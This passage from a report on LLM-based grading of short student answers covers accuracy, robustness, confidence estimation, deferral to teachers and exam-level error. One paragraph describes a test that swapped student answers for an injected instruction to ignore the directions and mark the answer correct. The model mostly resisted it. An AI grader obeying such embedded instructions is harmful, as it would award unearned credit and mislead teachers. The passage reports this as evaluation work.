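*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (January 2026) tested a larger model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, on SciEntsBank without any training. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and Cohen's kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Some of this drop would occur with any grader. The model most often confused "partially correct" with "correct", in both directions. It was also too lenient overall and frequently labelled irrelevant answers as partially correct, much like the smaller models in Cong and colleagues' study.

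The researchers then used software to alter the students' answers and graded them again. Paraphrasing and stray hyphens made little difference. Typing errors, scanning errors and extra filler words lowered agreement, which matters for young children's writing. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it the most.

The synonym result is limited evidence of a fault in the model, because the software picks synonyms without regard to context. It might turn Ana's "no current can flow" into "no present can flow". A teacher might not give that full marks either, but the test still treats the original grade as correct. The researchers examined two correct answers that the model had rejected after such changes, and found that the new words had altered the meaning or broken the grammar. The paraphrase result is a fairer test of whether the model can handle different wording.

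Another test replaced whole answers with fixed texts, such as "I don't know" or an instruction to ignore the directions and mark the answer correct. More than 90% of the time, the model chose a label that earns no credit. In some of the remaining cases, the answer was just the word "solution", and the model filled in the missing explanation from the teacher's reference answer, so the student would get credit for it.

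### Passing doubtful answers to a person

If a program could tell which of its grades were doubtful, it could pass those answers to a teacher and grade the rest alone. Researchers call this deferral. The share of answers that the program keeps is its coverage. To decide which ones to keep, it needs a measure of confidence, and there are three common ways to get one from a language model:

- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks the model to give a probability along with the grade.
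- **Token probabilities.** The software looks up how probable each possible grade was as the next piece of text. In the earlier example, Ben's 2 had a probability of 69%.
- **Agreement among repeated runs.** The software runs the same prompt several times and counts how often the grade comes out the same. If seven of ten runs give Ben a 2, the confidence is 0.7.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* used ten runs per answer. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, published in May 2026 by Cong's team, compared and combined all three measures using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

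| Model and task | Rule for keeping an answer | Coverage | Accuracy on the answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-72B, two labels | More than 55% of runs agree | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, two labels | More than 95% of runs agree | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, five labels | More than 55% of runs agree | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, five labels | More than 95% of runs agree | 54% | 64.1% |
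| gpt-oss-20b, two labels | None | 100% | 70.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, two labels | Top 60% by combined confidence | 60% | about 90% |

With ten runs, more than 95% agreement means that all ten gave the same label. Even when all ten agreed, nearly one in five of Qwen's two-label grades was wrong. Raising the required agreement from 55% to 95% would send another 126 of every 1,000 answers to the teacher, and the model had graded about half of those correctly.

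Repeating a prompt reveals only the errors that vary from run to run. If a model mistakes "frustrated" for a character trait, as several did on the ASAP-SAS question about Rose, it may do so on every run. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Six model configurations graded answers to 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams. When they had the rubric, repeated grading added nothing measurable, and a panel of six was no more reliable than a panel of two. However, language models wrote those answers, and students' answers are probably messier.

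The combined measure in the May study did much better, because it also uses marked answers. It works like this:

1. The researchers set aside 10% of SciEntsBank's unseen-domains answers, about 456, together with their human labels.
2. A program groups these answers by similarity of meaning and measures how mixed the labels in each group are. A group in which every answer is correct scores 0, one that is 90% correct scores 0.47, and an even split scores 1.
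3. Each new answer takes the score of the nearest group. If similar answers have mixed labels, the new one is probably ambiguous.
4. A second program, a random forest (a large set of decision trees), combines this score with the three confidence measures and the length of the answer. It learns from the same 456 answers to estimate the probability that a student's answer is correct.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between such a probability and the truth, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A program that gave every answer a probability of 42%, the share of correct answers in the data, would score 0.24. The last column groups answers into bands by predicted probability and shows the largest difference in any band between the prediction and the actual share of correct answers.

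| Measure | Brier score | Largest gap in any band |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.218 | 0.221 |
| Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.259 |
| Repeated runs | 0.186 | 0.279 |
| Combined, without the grouping | 0.172 | 0.155 |
| Combined, with the grouping | 0.138 | 0.100 |

Token probabilities are barely better than the constant guess. The researchers think this is because the probabilities mostly reflect how strongly the model favors a label, not how likely the label is to be right. The method may also be partly responsible, because it calculated the probabilities without any of the model's reasoning.

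The random forest does more than detect when the language model is uncertain. It seems to act as a second grader that has learned from marked answers and often disagrees with the first, so the jump from 70% to 90% accuracy doesn't necessarily show that the language model knows when it is wrong. Out of 100 answers, the language model graded about 70 correctly. The 60 it kept include 54 of those, so only about 16 of the 40 it deferred were graded correctly. On a two-label task, reversing those 40 grades would have been right more often than keeping them.

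A teacher could still benefit from this, because marking the 40 deferred answers correctly would leave about six errors in 100 instead of 30. But the teacher would have to mark 40% of the answers, in addition to those needed to set up the system.

### Confidence on unseen questions has not been tested

No published study seems to have tested whether a confidence measure tuned on one set of questions stays reliable on another. The May study did not test this, because its tuning and test sets almost certainly contain answers to the same questions.

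The grouping step may fail on new questions because it compares students' answers without looking at the question. Among the marked answers to the original bulb question, "It goes out because there is a gap in the circuit" belongs to a group in which every answer is correct. The same sentence is wrong for the rewired question, but the program would still match it to the old group and treat it as unambiguous.

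If a fine-tuned grader's confidence does not fall along with its accuracy on new questions, a confidence threshold chosen on last year's questions will let through many more errors than the teacher planned for.

The ten-run results for Qwen are less exposed to this problem, because nobody trained the model or tuned its votes on marked answers. But those results pool all the questions, so they don't show how much the 81% accuracy at full agreement varies from one question to another.

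A researcher could run the missing experiment with little work by tuning the confidence measure on half of the questions in the May study's data and testing it on the other half. Comparing the result with that from the original split would show how much the measure's reliability depends on having marked answers to the same questions.

### From single answers to a whole exam

Students usually pass or fail on their total score, so errors on single answers matter mainly through their sum. Random errors partly cancel, since some grades are too high and others too low. If the errors on *n* questions are independent and each is typically σ points, the typical error in the total is σ√*n* points, which becomes a smaller share of the maximum score as the exam gets longer. But a consistent bias of β points per question adds up to *n*β points, which remains the same share of the maximum.

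The table is for an exam with two-point questions and a grader whose random error is 0.65 points per question. In the last column, the grader is also too generous by an average of 0.2 points.

| Number of questions | Typical random error, share of the maximum | Effect of generosity, share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 5 | 15% | 10% |
| 20 | 7% | 10% |
| 80 | 4% | 10% |

The bias hardly matters on a single question, but by 20 questions it is the bigger problem. A slightly less accurate grader with no bias may therefore be the better choice for exams.

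Errors also fail to cancel if a student's answers tend to be misgraded in the same direction. Cong and colleagues found that unusual answers are harder to grade, and a student like Ben, who phrases things in his own way, will probably do so throughout the exam. A correlation of just 0.1 between the errors on any two of a student's answers raises the typical error over 20 questions from 7% to 12%. Studies that score each answer separately can't detect this.

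Grading errors also depend on how demanding the question is. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), agreement between models and human graders was highest on the simplest of four levels of question and fell steadily as the questions became more demanding. An exam made up mainly of demanding questions would therefore have larger errors than the average over all questions suggests. Giving the models structured criteria raised agreement for all four models tested.

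The drift toward "partially correct" also pulls students' totals toward half marks. If a grader changes a fifth of the 0s and a fifth of the 2s to 1s, every student's expected total moves a fifth of the way there. A student who deserves 80% would get 74% on average, and one who deserves 20% would get 26%. Students' expected rank order stays the same, but with a pass mark of 60%, a student who deserves 62% would expect to fail.

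Rank order and pass/fail decisions therefore need separate tests. A grader that gives every student two extra points still ranks the class perfectly, but it passes students who should have failed. If the university awards grades by rank, the extra points don't change anyone's grade.

*VEX*, the Virtual Exam Benchmark, is meant to measure how closely automated grading matches expert grading on whole exams. It contains about 31,000 answers by 173 students to 239 questions from a German-language university course on database systems. Experts marked 3,222 of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the test questions do not appear in the training data. To build a virtual exam, a program draws several test questions and adds up each student's marks, including only students who answered all of them. It can then compare the automated grader's ranking, pass/fail decisions and grade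 boundaries with those based on the expert marks, using either fixed pass marks or grading by rank.

The developers have not yet published any results. When they do, the number of virtual exams will be a poor guide to how precise the results are, because all the exams reuse the same students and questions. Each student has only about 19 expert-marked answers on average, so the exams must be short or overlap heavily. Students who skip questions will also be missing from many exams, and they may well be the ones closest to failing.

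Until such results exist, a school could have a teacher re-mark the whole papers of students near the pass mark, instead of individual answers that the model graded with low confidence. In the 20-question example, with a maximum of 40 points and no bias, the typical error in a student's total score is 2.9 points. To catch most of the wrong pass/fail decisions, the teacher would have to re-mark everyone within about six points of the pass mark, which in many classes would be a large share of the students.
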